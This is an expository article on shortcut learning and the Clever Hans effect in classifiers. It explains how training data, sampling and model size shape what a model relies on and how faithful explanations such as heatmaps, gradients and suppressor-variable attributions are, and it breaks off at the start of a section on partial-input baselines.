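# How training data and sampling affect the reliability of model explanations, and how to check that a model is right for the right reasons

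## What it means for a model to be right for the wrong reasons

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs, for example "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" to chest X-rays. Developers fit it to a large set of labeled examples and usually judge it by its accuracy on examples they held back. High accuracy doesn't show which features of the input produced the correct answers, and the model may be using something that merely accompanies the right answer in that data. Researchers compute explanations partly to find out which features a model uses, but the explanations depend on data too, and a different sample can yield a different explanation of the same model.

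In the best-known case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without; guessing gives 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays pooled from both hospitals, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH alone. On X-rays from a third system, in Indiana, it scored 0.815.

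The mixture was easier because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labeled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% of NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, with no other information from the image, scores 0.861 on the pooled test. A network can do this only if it can tell the hospitals apart, so Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital. It was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two. Heatmaps of the second network highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, although most other regions of the image were also enough to identify the hospital.

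Later accounts tend to treat the two networks as one. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), for instance, write in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* as if the pneumonia classifier itself had detected the token. The evidence about that classifier comes from its scores, most clearly in an experiment by Zech and colleagues. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. With equal rates, the model scored 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but the confidence interval around 0.641 reaches only 0.730. The experiment does not show which marks of the hospital the classifier used.

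This kind of success is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in Germany in the early 1900s. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked him questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with his hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with numbers on cards, as he describes in *Clever Hans* (1907). Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present could see the card. With large blinders on, he was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he could not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made unintentionally when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst also noticed that Hans never seemed to look at the objects he was supposed to count, but strained to see the questioner.

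More of the usual demonstrations would not have exposed this, because the questioner nearly always knew the answer. Pfungst had to ask the questions with the cue removed.

### Shortcuts, core features and groups

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a reason the task accepts, so that relying on it fails when the association breaks. A *core feature* is one that the task does accept as a reason for the answer. The *spurious correlation* is the association in the data between the shortcut and the label. In the X-ray case the marks of the hospital are the shortcut, the appearance of the lungs is the core feature, and the gap between 34.2% and 1.2% is the source of the spurious correlation. The Clever Hans effect is then high measured accuracy that rests on a shortcut. (One image classifier even recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of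 the photograph.)

In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, the training images show stars only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. A simple network classified new images of the same kind accurately but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared in other positions. This failure differs from overfitting. A model that overfits has memorised its training examples and does badly on any new data, whereas a model with a shortcut does well on new data that share the spurious correlation, including a test set split off at random from the same collection. The stars and moons can be told apart by at least three rules, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller. Shape is the intended rule only because people judge it to be, and nothing in the images indicates that.

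It can be hard to tell when a model is right for the wrong reasons, because it may still predict well on new data. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung and which therefore appear in many X-rays with that diagnosis. A model that detects tubes might score well at many hospitals and still miss a collapsed lung in an emergency patient who has no tube yet. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) discuss a model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to return to hospital. These patients are in fact at greater risk, but hospitals had given them better care, and the records reflected the results. The asthma rule could keep predicting well for years, until a hospital acted on it and gave those patients less attention. Ross and colleagues therefore call a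 model right for the right reasons only if its rules generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem.

To measure the damage from a shortcut, one sorts the data into *groups*, each containing all examples with the same label and the same value of the shortcut. With two labels and a shortcut that is either present or absent, there are four groups.

### The arithmetic of four groups

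Suppose that the labels are A and B, and that the data divide as follows: 49% are A without the shortcut, 1% are A with it, 1% are B without it, and 49% are B with it. A model that uses only the shortcut answers B whenever the shortcut is present and A otherwise. It gets every example in the two large groups right and every example in the two small groups wrong. On new data with the same make-up its accuracy is

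0.49 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 + 0.01 × 0 + 0.49 × 1 = 0.98.

The model's *average group accuracy*, the mean of the four groups' accuracies, is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.50, which is also its plain accuracy on a test set with groups of equal size. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest of the four, is 0.

By comparison, a model that uses the core feature, though imperfectly, and is right 95% of the time in every group scores 95% on all three measures. A developer who chooses between the two models by ordinary test accuracy will pick the shortcut model over the sounder one.

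Trained networks come close to these idealised numbers. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) built an artificial dataset called Squares to produce biased models on which to compare correction methods. Each image shows a small red square on a plain background. The label depends on whether the square is dark or bright, and the brightness of the background is the shortcut. In the symmetric version, the groups have the 49/1/1/49 proportions. Delzer and Bender treated a second dataset, Camelyon17, the same way. It contains microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases, taken here from two hospitals whose images differ in colour, so it closely resembles the X-ray case.

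| Accuracy (%) | Shortcut-only rule | Network on Squares | Network on Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data, with the training proportions | 98 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| Test data with equal groups | 50 | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| Worst group in that test | 0 | 1.8 | 9.2 |

The validation set for Squares had 200 images, only four of them from the small groups. The reported accuracies are consistent with a network that misclassified all four and one of the other 196. Few developers would worry about five errors in 200 images. On the balanced test set, which had 400 images per group, the network's 1.8% accuracy in the worst group means it classified about seven images correctly.

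Accuracy on the training data did not reveal the shortcut either. The Squares network was 100% correct in every training group, including the small ones, because it had memorised the sixteen images that contradicted the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy is informative only on data that the model has not fitted, and someone must first know or guess the shortcut to form the groups. An auditor who does not know the shortcut has to look for it, usually by using explanations.

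### Kinds of explanation

A *feature attribution* gives each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, a score for its part in one prediction. For images, the scores form a heatmap. The simplest version is the input gradient, which scores feature *d* by ∂ŷ/∂x_d, the rate at which the model's predicted probability ŷ changes with x_d. It is quick to compute, but Ross and colleagues point out that it can be close to zero for every feature when the input is far from the boundary between two classes, so it gives little information about which features mattered.

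*Concept-based explanations* explain a model's output through ideas that people can name, such as "watermark" or "stripes", instead of single pixels. Researchers run examples with and without the concept through the model, record its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), and fit a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to the boundary is a *concept vector*, and the slope of the model's output along that direction measures how sensitive the model is to the concept.

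*Rankings of training examples* trace a prediction back to the data by estimating how much the prediction would change if the developers had left each example out. If the top-ranked examples for a Mount Sinai X-ray all came from Mount Sinai but showed lungs with little in common, an auditor would have reason to suspect that the model relied on the hospital's marks on the images.

A *counterfactual example* is an input changed just enough to change the model's prediction. Delzer and Bender show two for a classifier of smiling faces, trained on photographs in which a watermark was usually bolder on the smiling ones. One changes the mouth into a smile, while the other leaves the mouth as it was and makes the watermark more opaque, which suggests that the classifier uses the watermark. The altered image has to remain realistic, because a faint pattern of noise can also change the prediction without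 showing which features the classifier uses.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what the model relied on, and *plausible* if it names what a person would expect a good model to rely on. An explanation of a sound model can be both, but an explanation of a model that uses a shortcut cannot. For example, if a classifier relies on the hospital's token in the corner of the image, a faithful heatmap highlights that corner. A heatmap that highlights the lungs is misleading, even if a radiologist finds it reassuring.

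Ross and colleagues found a clear example when they joined measurements of iris flowers to records of breast tumours, row by row, so that either set could predict the label. Their network's accuracy averaged 92% but fell to 81% when they removed the four flower measurements from the test rows, so the network was using the flowers. Some of the drop may have occurred because rows without those measurements are unlike anything in training, but a network that ignored the flowers would have lost no accuracy. They then applied LIME, a popular attribution method that perturbs an input many times and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. LIME identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement, which would have satisfied anyone checking a cancer model. Input gradients did show the network's dependence on the flowers, so the error came from LIME.

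A person can judge whether an explanation is plausible by looking at it. Checking whether it is faithful requires comparing it with the model's behaviour, usually by changing the feature in question and watching the prediction, as Pfungst did with the blinders. The comparison must also be with the model we want to explain. A heatmap from the network that identified hospitals may be faithful to that network, but it cannot establish what the pneumonia classifier relied on.

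### Where data enter an explanation

Data affect explanations at three points. The first is training, where the data shape the model and so determine what there is to explain. The pneumonia networks had the same architecture whether they were trained with equal pneumonia rates across hospitals or with a hundredfold difference, but a faithful explanation should differ between the two cases.

Many feature attributions also compare the input with *reference data*, which can be a set of examples or a single baseline input. For a model that adds up its features with weights w_d, a common attribution for feature *d* is w_d(x_d − r_d), where x_d is the feature's value in the input and r_d is its value in the reference. Suppose the feature is the brightness of the spot where the token sits. If the reference is an X-ray without a token, the score is large. If the reference is another X-ray from the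 same hospital with the same token in the same place, x_d equals r_d and the score is zero. The score changes even though the input, the model and its weight on the token stay the same.

Finally, someone chooses the examples to inspect. These include *probe data*, the examples that researchers run through a model to find out what its internal parts represent, and the few examples whose heatmaps an auditor looks at. Researchers whose probe set has no tokens will not find a part that responds to them. Delzer and Bender note that heatmaps can look valid for inputs without the shortcut, even though the model relies on it elsewhere. An auditor can also miss the relevant examples by chance. With groups of 49, 1, 1 and 49%, an auditor who draws twenty examples at random has a 67% chance (0.98 to the twentieth power) of drawing none from the two small groups, where the shortcut and the core feature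 point to different answers.

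## How correlated training data shapes a model and its explanations

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to minimise the error on the training examples. When a shortcut and a core feature both predict the label, many settings of the weights reach almost the same low error, some by relying on the shortcut and others on the core feature. The network is more likely to rely on the shortcut when the spurious correlation is stronger. Its reliance also depends on how easy each feature is to learn and whether the network can memorise the examples that contradict the shortcut.

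### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training methods to produce networks that rely on simple features, even when more complex ones predict the label equally well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simpler when a model needs fewer thresholds to separate the classes with it. The paper uses datasets built from two kinds of feature. A linear feature needs one threshold, because its values are above zero for all positive examples and below zero for all negative ones. With a "slab" feature, the two classes alternate in bands along the axis, so a model needs four thresholds to separate five bands.

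Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one linear feature and many five-band slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, so that it carried no information about the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the slab features changed nothing, even in a version with 249 of them. The networks could learn the slab features, since they reached 100% accuracy when trained on data without the linear feature.

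The same thing happened with images that had a handwritten digit stacked on a small photograph. One class paired the digit zero with a car, and the other paired the digit one with a truck. Four standard image networks classified these perfectly from the digit alone, and scrambling the photographs did not change their output. The photographs also contained usable information, since a network trained on them alone was 95.4% accurate.

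Networks can rely mainly on a simple feature even when more complex features predict the labels better. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear feature so that it could predict at most 95% of labels, while each slab feature (now with seven bands) still predicted all of them. The networks relied on the linear feature anyway and scored 94 to 95% on new data. Searching over learning rates and other training settings did not help, and neither did averaging the predictions of several networks, because each one relied on the same simple feature.

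Shah and colleagues also proved that this must happen in a simplified case. In a network with one hidden layer and *d* input features, the weights on the linear feature grow to roughly √*d* times the size of the weights on a three-band slab, which barely change from their random starting values.

These datasets are artificial, and it is only a hypothesis that shortcuts in real data are usually the simpler features. The hypothesis seems plausible for a metal token in the corner of an X-ray, which looks much the same every time, whereas pneumonia varies. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work used partly synthetic images because features are easier to define in them. Their own rigorous definition covers networks with one hidden layer, which are far smaller than the ones people use in practice.

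### Memorised minorities

The examples in the small groups contradict the shortcut, but a network can fit them and still rely on it, as the Squares network described by Delzer and Bender did with all sixteen of its counterexamples. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied how this depends on model size, using two image datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, because few of the men are blond. In Waterbirds, the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the shortcut was the background, water or land.

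With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size. Sagawa and colleagues therefore gave examples in small groups more weight, so that each group contributed equally to the training error. This worked for small models. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 74.4% for the narrowest network but below 40% for networks large enough to fit every training example. On Waterbirds, it was 73.4% for the best small model and 57.6% for the best large one. Average accuracy improved with model size on both datasets.

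Their explanation is that a large network can fit any single example by using its random details, and that training tends towards solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. They tested this on artificial data with 3,000 training examples, 10% of which contradicted the shortcut. A model that relies on the shortcut has to memorise those 300. The core features in this data are noisy, and the noise level implies that the best rule based on them misclassifies about 16% of examples. A model that relies on the core features would therefore have to memorise about 480, so the shortcut requires less memorising. If half of the examples contradicted the shortcut, relying on it would mean memorising 1,500, and the core features would require less.

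The experiments fit this account. With 10% counterexamples, the best small model reached 71.5% accuracy on the worst group, while very large models levelled off at around 45%. When the groups were equal in size, the large models did better than all the small ones. Increasing model size also stopped hurting worst-group accuracy when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut with uninformative noise.

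A version of the argument has been proved for linear models. Training without a penalty on the weights converges to the solution that fits every example with the smallest sum of squared weights (for a fixed margin between the classes). Each memorised example adds to that sum, which grows with the number of counterexamples if the model uses the shortcut, and with the number of all examples if it uses a noisy core feature. Giving examples from the small groups more weight in the loss does not help, because it leaves this solution unchanged. Removing examples from the large groups does change it. A large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the CelebA data was 84.9% accurate in its worst group.

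The number of memorised examples can't be the whole explanation, though. In the experiment with the noisy linear feature, a network that used the slabs would not have needed to memorise anything. The networks still relied on the linear feature and reached 98 to 99.9% accuracy on the training data, so they must have memorised most of the examples that the linear feature alone would misclassify. Sagawa and colleagues had made their two kinds of feature equally easy to learn, which isolated the effect of memorisation. In real data, the shortcut may both be simpler and require less memorisation.

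### Larger models and broader pretraining

Sagawa and colleagues trained networks that are small by current standards. Many developers now start from a foundation model, already trained on a very large and varied collection of data, and fit only a small classifier to their own data. This could help if the foundation model already represents the core feature in a way that is easy for the classifier to use, but it could also make the shortcut easier to use.

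Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, conclude from other researchers' studies that neither scale nor self-supervised training (training without human labels) inherently prevents models from learning shortcuts. Their main example is foundation models for pathology, whose internal activations encode differences in scanners and in how laboratories prepare tissue. If one laboratory supplies most of the cancer cases, a classifier built on these activations can easily learn to recognise the laboratory. They add that medical data are often scarce and expensive, which makes one shortcut more likely to dominate.

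This is evidence that shortcuts persist in large pretrained models, but we can't tell from it whether they are less common there. To find out, we would need to compare models of different sizes, with and without pretraining, on the same shortcut. The answer may also depend on the data, since Sagawa and colleagues note that larger models cope better with some other kinds of change between training and use.

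### Two identical features

So far the shortcut and the core feature have differed in how simple or how noisy they are. Suppose instead that two features are equal in every training example, x₁ = x₂, and that the correct output is their shared value. A linear model computes

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)x₁,

which is correct whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. The input gradient of this model is (w₁, w₂), so the explanation can be (1, 0), (0, 1) or anything between them. It can even be (3, −2). The models all make the same predictions on any test set in which the features are still equal, so more data of the same kind can't separate them.

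In this case the starting weights determine the explanation. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to its feature's value. The two features have the same values, so both weights change by the same amount at every step and the difference w₁ − w₂ stays constant. If training starts from (0.3, −0.1), the difference is 0.4 and the weights end at (0.7, 0.3). If the starting values are the other way round, they end at (0.3, 0.7). A penalty on large weights would pull the two towards equality, but this too would be a choice by the developer, with no support from the data. (Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features, can split the credit differently again, depending on the reference data.)

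Each of these explanations is faithful to its own model. The models' outputs differ only when x₁ and x₂ differ. For an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the output is w₁, which could be 1, 0.7 or 0. If x₁ is the core feature and x₂ the shortcut, a model with weights (1, 0) still works on such inputs and one with (0, 1) fails completely, although they had identical scores in training. The flower and tumour measurements in the experiment by Ross and colleagues were similarly interchangeable.

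Real features are more often near copies of each other than exact copies. Suppose that x₁, x₂ and the label are all +1 or −1, that x₁ always matches the label, and that x₂ matches it in 98% of examples, as in the 49/1/1/49 data. If the model predicts the sign of f(x), weights of (0.51, 0.49) are 100% accurate, as are weights of (1, 0), while weights of (0.49, 0.51) are 98% accurate. The models with weights (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) have almost the same gradient but make opposite predictions in the small groups, where x₁ and x₂ disagree.

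Resampling the training data also affects the model and its explanations. In ordinary least-squares regression with noisy labels, the standard error of each weight is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated, where r is their correlation. In this example r is 0.96, so the factor is about 3.6. Models trained on two random samples from the same population can therefore have quite different weights and explanations but predict about equally well. The number of counterexamples also varies by chance. At a rate of 2%, a sample of 800 contains 16 on average, but anywhere from 8 to 24 would not be unusual.

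### Retraining with another seed

Developers can see the same ambiguity in large networks by training them repeatedly with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and other random choices. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They distinguish this from cases where using the shortcut improves accuracy on the data. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, sometimes using information not in the photograph, so the most accurate model for that data had to use the ink. In an underspecified problem, a model that uses the core feature could score just as well, but the procedure doesn't ensure that training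 finds that model.

They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on many more images. The copies of each network differed only in their random seeds. One of the tests, ObjectNet, contains familiar objects in varied settings.

| Mean accuracy in % (standard deviation across seeds) | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
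| Pixelated images | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Images with altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

BiT was much more accurate on the difficult images, so size or pretraining helped. But its accuracy still varied between seeds, and with altered contrast it varied more than twice as much as ResNet-50's. Accuracy on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of which copies would do well on the distorted images.

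D'Amour and colleagues also measured how much models relied on one shortcut, the association between gender and profession. They trained the language model BERT from scratch five times, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. On the standard test, the correlation between the models' ratings and people's was between 0.87 and 0.90 for all 100 models. They then compared how similar each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and repeated this for many professions. A model that did not use gender would show no difference on average. The correlation between these differences and the actual percentage of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the random seed.

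D'Amour and colleagues measured outputs, not feature attributions, so their results don't show how much a heatmap changes after retraining. The results do imply that some explanations should change, because a copy of BERT that relies strongly on gender needs a different explanation from one that relies on it weakly. Attributions can also vary more than behaviour does. In the example with identical features, the gradients differed between models that gave the same answer to every natural input. An auditor therefore can't assume that findings from one trained model apply to a retrained version, even if the code and data are unchanged and the accuracy is within a tenth of a percent.

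### Features that help without predicting the label

A model can also have good reason to use a feature that is unrelated to the label. Suppose that a signal s is either +1 or −1 and is the label we want to predict. We can't observe it directly. One feature measures the signal plus a disturbance d, and the other measures only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d.

The disturbance is independent of the signal, so x₂ alone predicts the label no better than chance. But subtracting x₂ from x₁ gives exactly the signal, s. The best model therefore has weights (1, −1), so x₂ gets as much weight as x₁, even though only x₁ contains the signal. Statisticians call x₂ a *suppressor variable* because the model uses it to cancel noise in another feature.

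If s = 1 and d = 3, the input is (4, 3). With a baseline of zero, the attributions are 4 and −3, which add up to the correct output of 1. A reader might think that x₂ was strong evidence against the positive label. If s = 1 and d = −2, the input is (−1, −2) and the attributions are −1 and 2, so x₂ now looks like the only evidence in favour. The label is the same in both cases, and x₂ contains no information about it.

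*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021), which builds on 2014 work by Haufe and colleagues, gives a medical example. Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. An accurate model will use the patient's sex to adjust the marker. A doctor who sees sex highlighted in the explanation may wrongly conclude that sex is associated with the disease, or even causes it.

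Wilming and colleagues tested many explanation methods, including LIME, on linear classifiers of synthetic images in which they knew which pixels were related to the label. Most of the methods could not distinguish those pixels from suppressors. Permutation importance, a common method that doesn't use gradients, has the same problem. It shuffles a feature's values among the examples and measures how much worse the model gets. In the example above, if d has a mean of zero and a variance of 9, shuffling x₂ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 18, and shuffling x₁ raises it to 20, so x₂ appears almost as important as x₁ even though only x₁ is related to the label.

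*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives general formulas for a version in which both features contain noise. Let c be the correlation between the noise in the two features, s₁² the variance of the noise in x₁, and α a scaling factor. Removing the suppressor from the model increases the squared error by α²c²s₁², and shuffling it increases the error by twice as much, so both methods give the suppressor some importance whenever the noise is correlated.

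They consider this a defect because they think a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. An auditor has reason to disagree, at least in part, because the model does depend on x₂. If the sensor that measures x₂ failed and always read zero, the model's output for the first input would be 4 instead of 1, so an explanation that left x₂ out would be unfaithful. The example does show that a highlighted feature is not necessarily predictive. An explanation can also miss a predictive feature. If two identical features predict the label perfectly, a model with weights (1, 0) doesn't use the second, so that feature gets no credit.

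For a linear model, one can see each feature's relation to the label separately by calculating the feature's covariance with the model's output, which Haufe and colleagues call the activation pattern. In the example, the output x₁ − x₂ equals s. Its covariance with x₂ is the covariance of s with d, which is zero, and its covariance with x₁ is the variance of s, which is 1. The same difficulty arises in predicting behaviour from brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* converts the weights to activation patterns because raw weights can highlight places that have no relevant signal and only help cancel noise.

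The activation pattern describes which features vary with the model's output in the data, and the weights describe how the model calculates that output. An auditor should look at both when an explanation highlights the background. If the background is associated with the label, it may be a shortcut. Otherwise, the model may be using it to correct for something else, such as the lighting, and the auditor has to judge separately whether that is acceptable for the task.

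### When gradients highlight the features that carry the label

The highlighted features in the examples so far affected the prediction being explained, but gradients can also highlight parts of an image that the model does not use for that image. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) shows this with a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the others. The networks were 99.99% accurate, and their predictions almost never changed when Shah and colleagues blanked out the square, so they were using the digit. Yet the gradients highlighted both the digit and the square.

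When Shah and colleagues put the digit at the top of every image and trained new networks, the gradients highlighted only the digit. They concluded that the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call *feature leakage*.

For example, suppose an input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, depending on the label, and all the others are zero. A model that adds up the first five numbers is always right. Its gradient is 1 for each of those five and 0 for the rest, whichever of the five contains the signal, because changing any of them would change the output. A linear model's gradient is the same for every input, so it cannot show which number contains the signal in a particular input. The gradient of a network with a hidden layer could in principle show this, but Shah and colleagues proved that, in the limit of very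 wide networks, there is an optimal solution whose gradient is also equal across the first five numbers and zero for the rest. In practice, networks with 10,000 hidden units showed this pattern.

In *adversarial training*, developers train a network on inputs altered slightly in whatever way most increases its error. The gradients of networks trained this way, however, highlighted only the digit in BlockMNIST and only the number that contained the signal in the small example. Ordinary networks were just as accurate, so comparing accuracy would not have revealed that the ordinary networks' gradients were less informative.

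Shah and colleagues also looked for the effect in four ordinary image datasets, where nobody knows the right explanation in advance. They ranked the pixels of each image by the size of their gradients and made two new datasets, one with only the highest-ranked pixels and one with only the lowest. They trained a new network on each and compared the accuracies. If gradients highlight the pixels that best predict the label, the network trained on the highest-ranked pixels should do better. For ordinary networks, this was true on a dataset of house numbers. On a dataset of clothing, the gradients were mostly no better than a random ranking. On two datasets of photographs, the network trained on the highest-ranked pixels did worse whenever they kept fewer than 40% of the pixels. For adversarially trained networks, training on the highest-ranked pixels gave better accuracy on all four datasets.

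This test measures whether the highlighted pixels are useful to a new network, not whether the original network used them. If x₁ = x₂ and a model relies only on x₁, a perfectly faithful gradient ranks x₁ first and x₂ last, but a new network can predict the label equally well from either. The comparison then gives a difference of zero, the same as for a random ranking. BlockMNIST is stronger evidence because the networks' behaviour there shows which part of the image they used.

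Adversarial training also produces a different model, so it can't explain one already in use. A clearer heatmap doesn't mean that the model relies on better features. In the earlier experiments on simplicity bias, Shah and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks still didn't use the complex features. If the simple feature is a shortcut, adversarial training may just make it easier to see, which is still useful to an auditor.

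## Deciding which reasons are right and testing the data for shortcuts

An explanation may reveal that a model uses an image's background, but the auditor still has to decide whether that is acceptable. Several simple tests can then show whether the data contain a shortcut, without using an explanation method.

### Three criteria for a right reason

Under the strictest, causal criterion, a feature is a right reason if it causes the label or is part of what the label means. A hull, for example, is part of what makes something a boat. In medicine, the label often causes the feature instead, as when pneumonia causes cloudy areas on an X-ray. An auditor would want to accept those areas as a right reason, so the criterion has to include effects of the disease. But a chest tube is still a shortcut even though it is also an effect of a collapsed lung.

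Another criterion is stability, which means that the association between the feature and the label holds wherever people will use the model. An auditor can measure this only with data from those places. For example, the asthma rule for pneumonia patients would have held only until a hospital acted on it.

The remaining criterion is whether a domain expert accepts the feature as a reason. Experts can foresee changes that have not yet appeared in any data, but they may also reject a real signal because it is unfamiliar.

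The criteria lead to different conclusions about scene context in object recognition. Suppose a classifier recognises boats partly by the water around them. Water neither causes a boat nor is part of one, so it fails the causal criterion. The link between water and boats is stable if people use the classifier to sort holiday photographs, but not if a harbour uses it to count boats in dry storage. An expert on vision might well accept water as a reason, because people seem to use context too, as Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) point out in *Noise or Signal*. But context can also cause errors. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) mention in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* a network that labelled a monkey holding a guitar as a human, because the guitars in its training data appeared with people.

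Water is therefore a shortcut for the harbour but perhaps not for the holiday photographs. Suppressor variables, which help a model cancel noise without predicting the label, need a similar judgement. It is best to make these decisions before looking at any explanations, since it is easy to justify whatever a heatmap highlights after seeing it.

### What removing a feature costs

Removing doubtful features can lower accuracy even if they add no information, as Khani and Liang (2020) showed in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. Researchers already knew that this could happen when the core features are too noisy to predict the label on their own, or when the removal damages them. Khani and Liang excluded both cases and found that accuracy could still fall when there was too little training data to determine the weights of all the core features.

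In one of their examples there are three core features. The label y and the spurious feature s are both exact sums of them:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃.

The only training example is z = (1, 0, 0), with s = 1 and y = 2. It contains no information about z₂ or z₃, so many sets of weights fit it, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without s, the model puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and nothing on the others, for a sum of 4. With s, it puts a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, for a sum of only 2. Its output is then

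z₁ + s = 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃.

This happens to be right about z₂ but is wrong about z₃. The correct answer is 2 for both (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The model with s outputs 2 for the first input and −2 for the second, while the model without s outputs 0 for both. Removing s therefore makes predictions worse for people who differ mainly in z₂ and better for those who differ mainly in z₃. If the two features are uncorrelated and have mean zero, removing s increases the mean squared error whenever the variance of z₂ is more than three times that of z₃.

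Khani and Liang also proved that knowing how s relates to the label is not enough to predict whether removing s will help. Even if s and the label are independent in both the training and the test data, the model that uses s can have the lower error. Whether it does depends on how the other features vary.

They found the same pattern in neural networks. In one task, two networks had to recognise whether a celebrity in a CelebA photograph was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was whether the person wore earrings. One network received this information as an extra input and the other did not.

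| People in the photographs | Share of data (%) | Accuracy with earrings input (%) | Accuracy without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Only earrings | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| Only lipstick | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 |
| Everyone | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 |

Removing the input cost one point of ordinary accuracy, but it raised average group accuracy from 73.3% to 77.6% and worst-group accuracy from 33.3% to 59.1%. The losses fell on the groups in which earrings and lipstick went together. (The photographs may still show the earrings, so the second network could in principle have detected them for itself.)

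The trade-off was harsher in toxic comment detection. Khani and Liang replaced 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "black", with a placeholder, and overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless ones but fell by 40 points on toxic ones. Part of the loss came from the labels, since annotators had marked even "username is gay" as toxic. The replacement also removed real information, because some comments are insulting only when they refer to certain groups.

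Removing one shortcut can also make a model rely more on another. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour from a lipstick classifier that used both hair colour and earrings, its accuracy on people with only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

The CelebA networks had only 1,000 labelled examples, and in a similar experiment with handwritten digits, removing a feature lowered accuracy less when the training set was larger. Khani and Liang also used the network with the earrings input to label another 50,000 unlabelled photographs, then trained a network without that input on both sets. This second network scored 83.2% overall and 58.7% in its worst group, so it regained most of the lost accuracy and kept nearly all of the improvement for that group. A drop in accuracy after removing a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature was a right reason.

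### Withholding part of the input

The easiest way to test a dataset is to train a new model on only a part of each input that should not be enough to give the answer. If this *partial-input baseline* does much better than always guessing the most common label, the data contain unintended clues to the answer.

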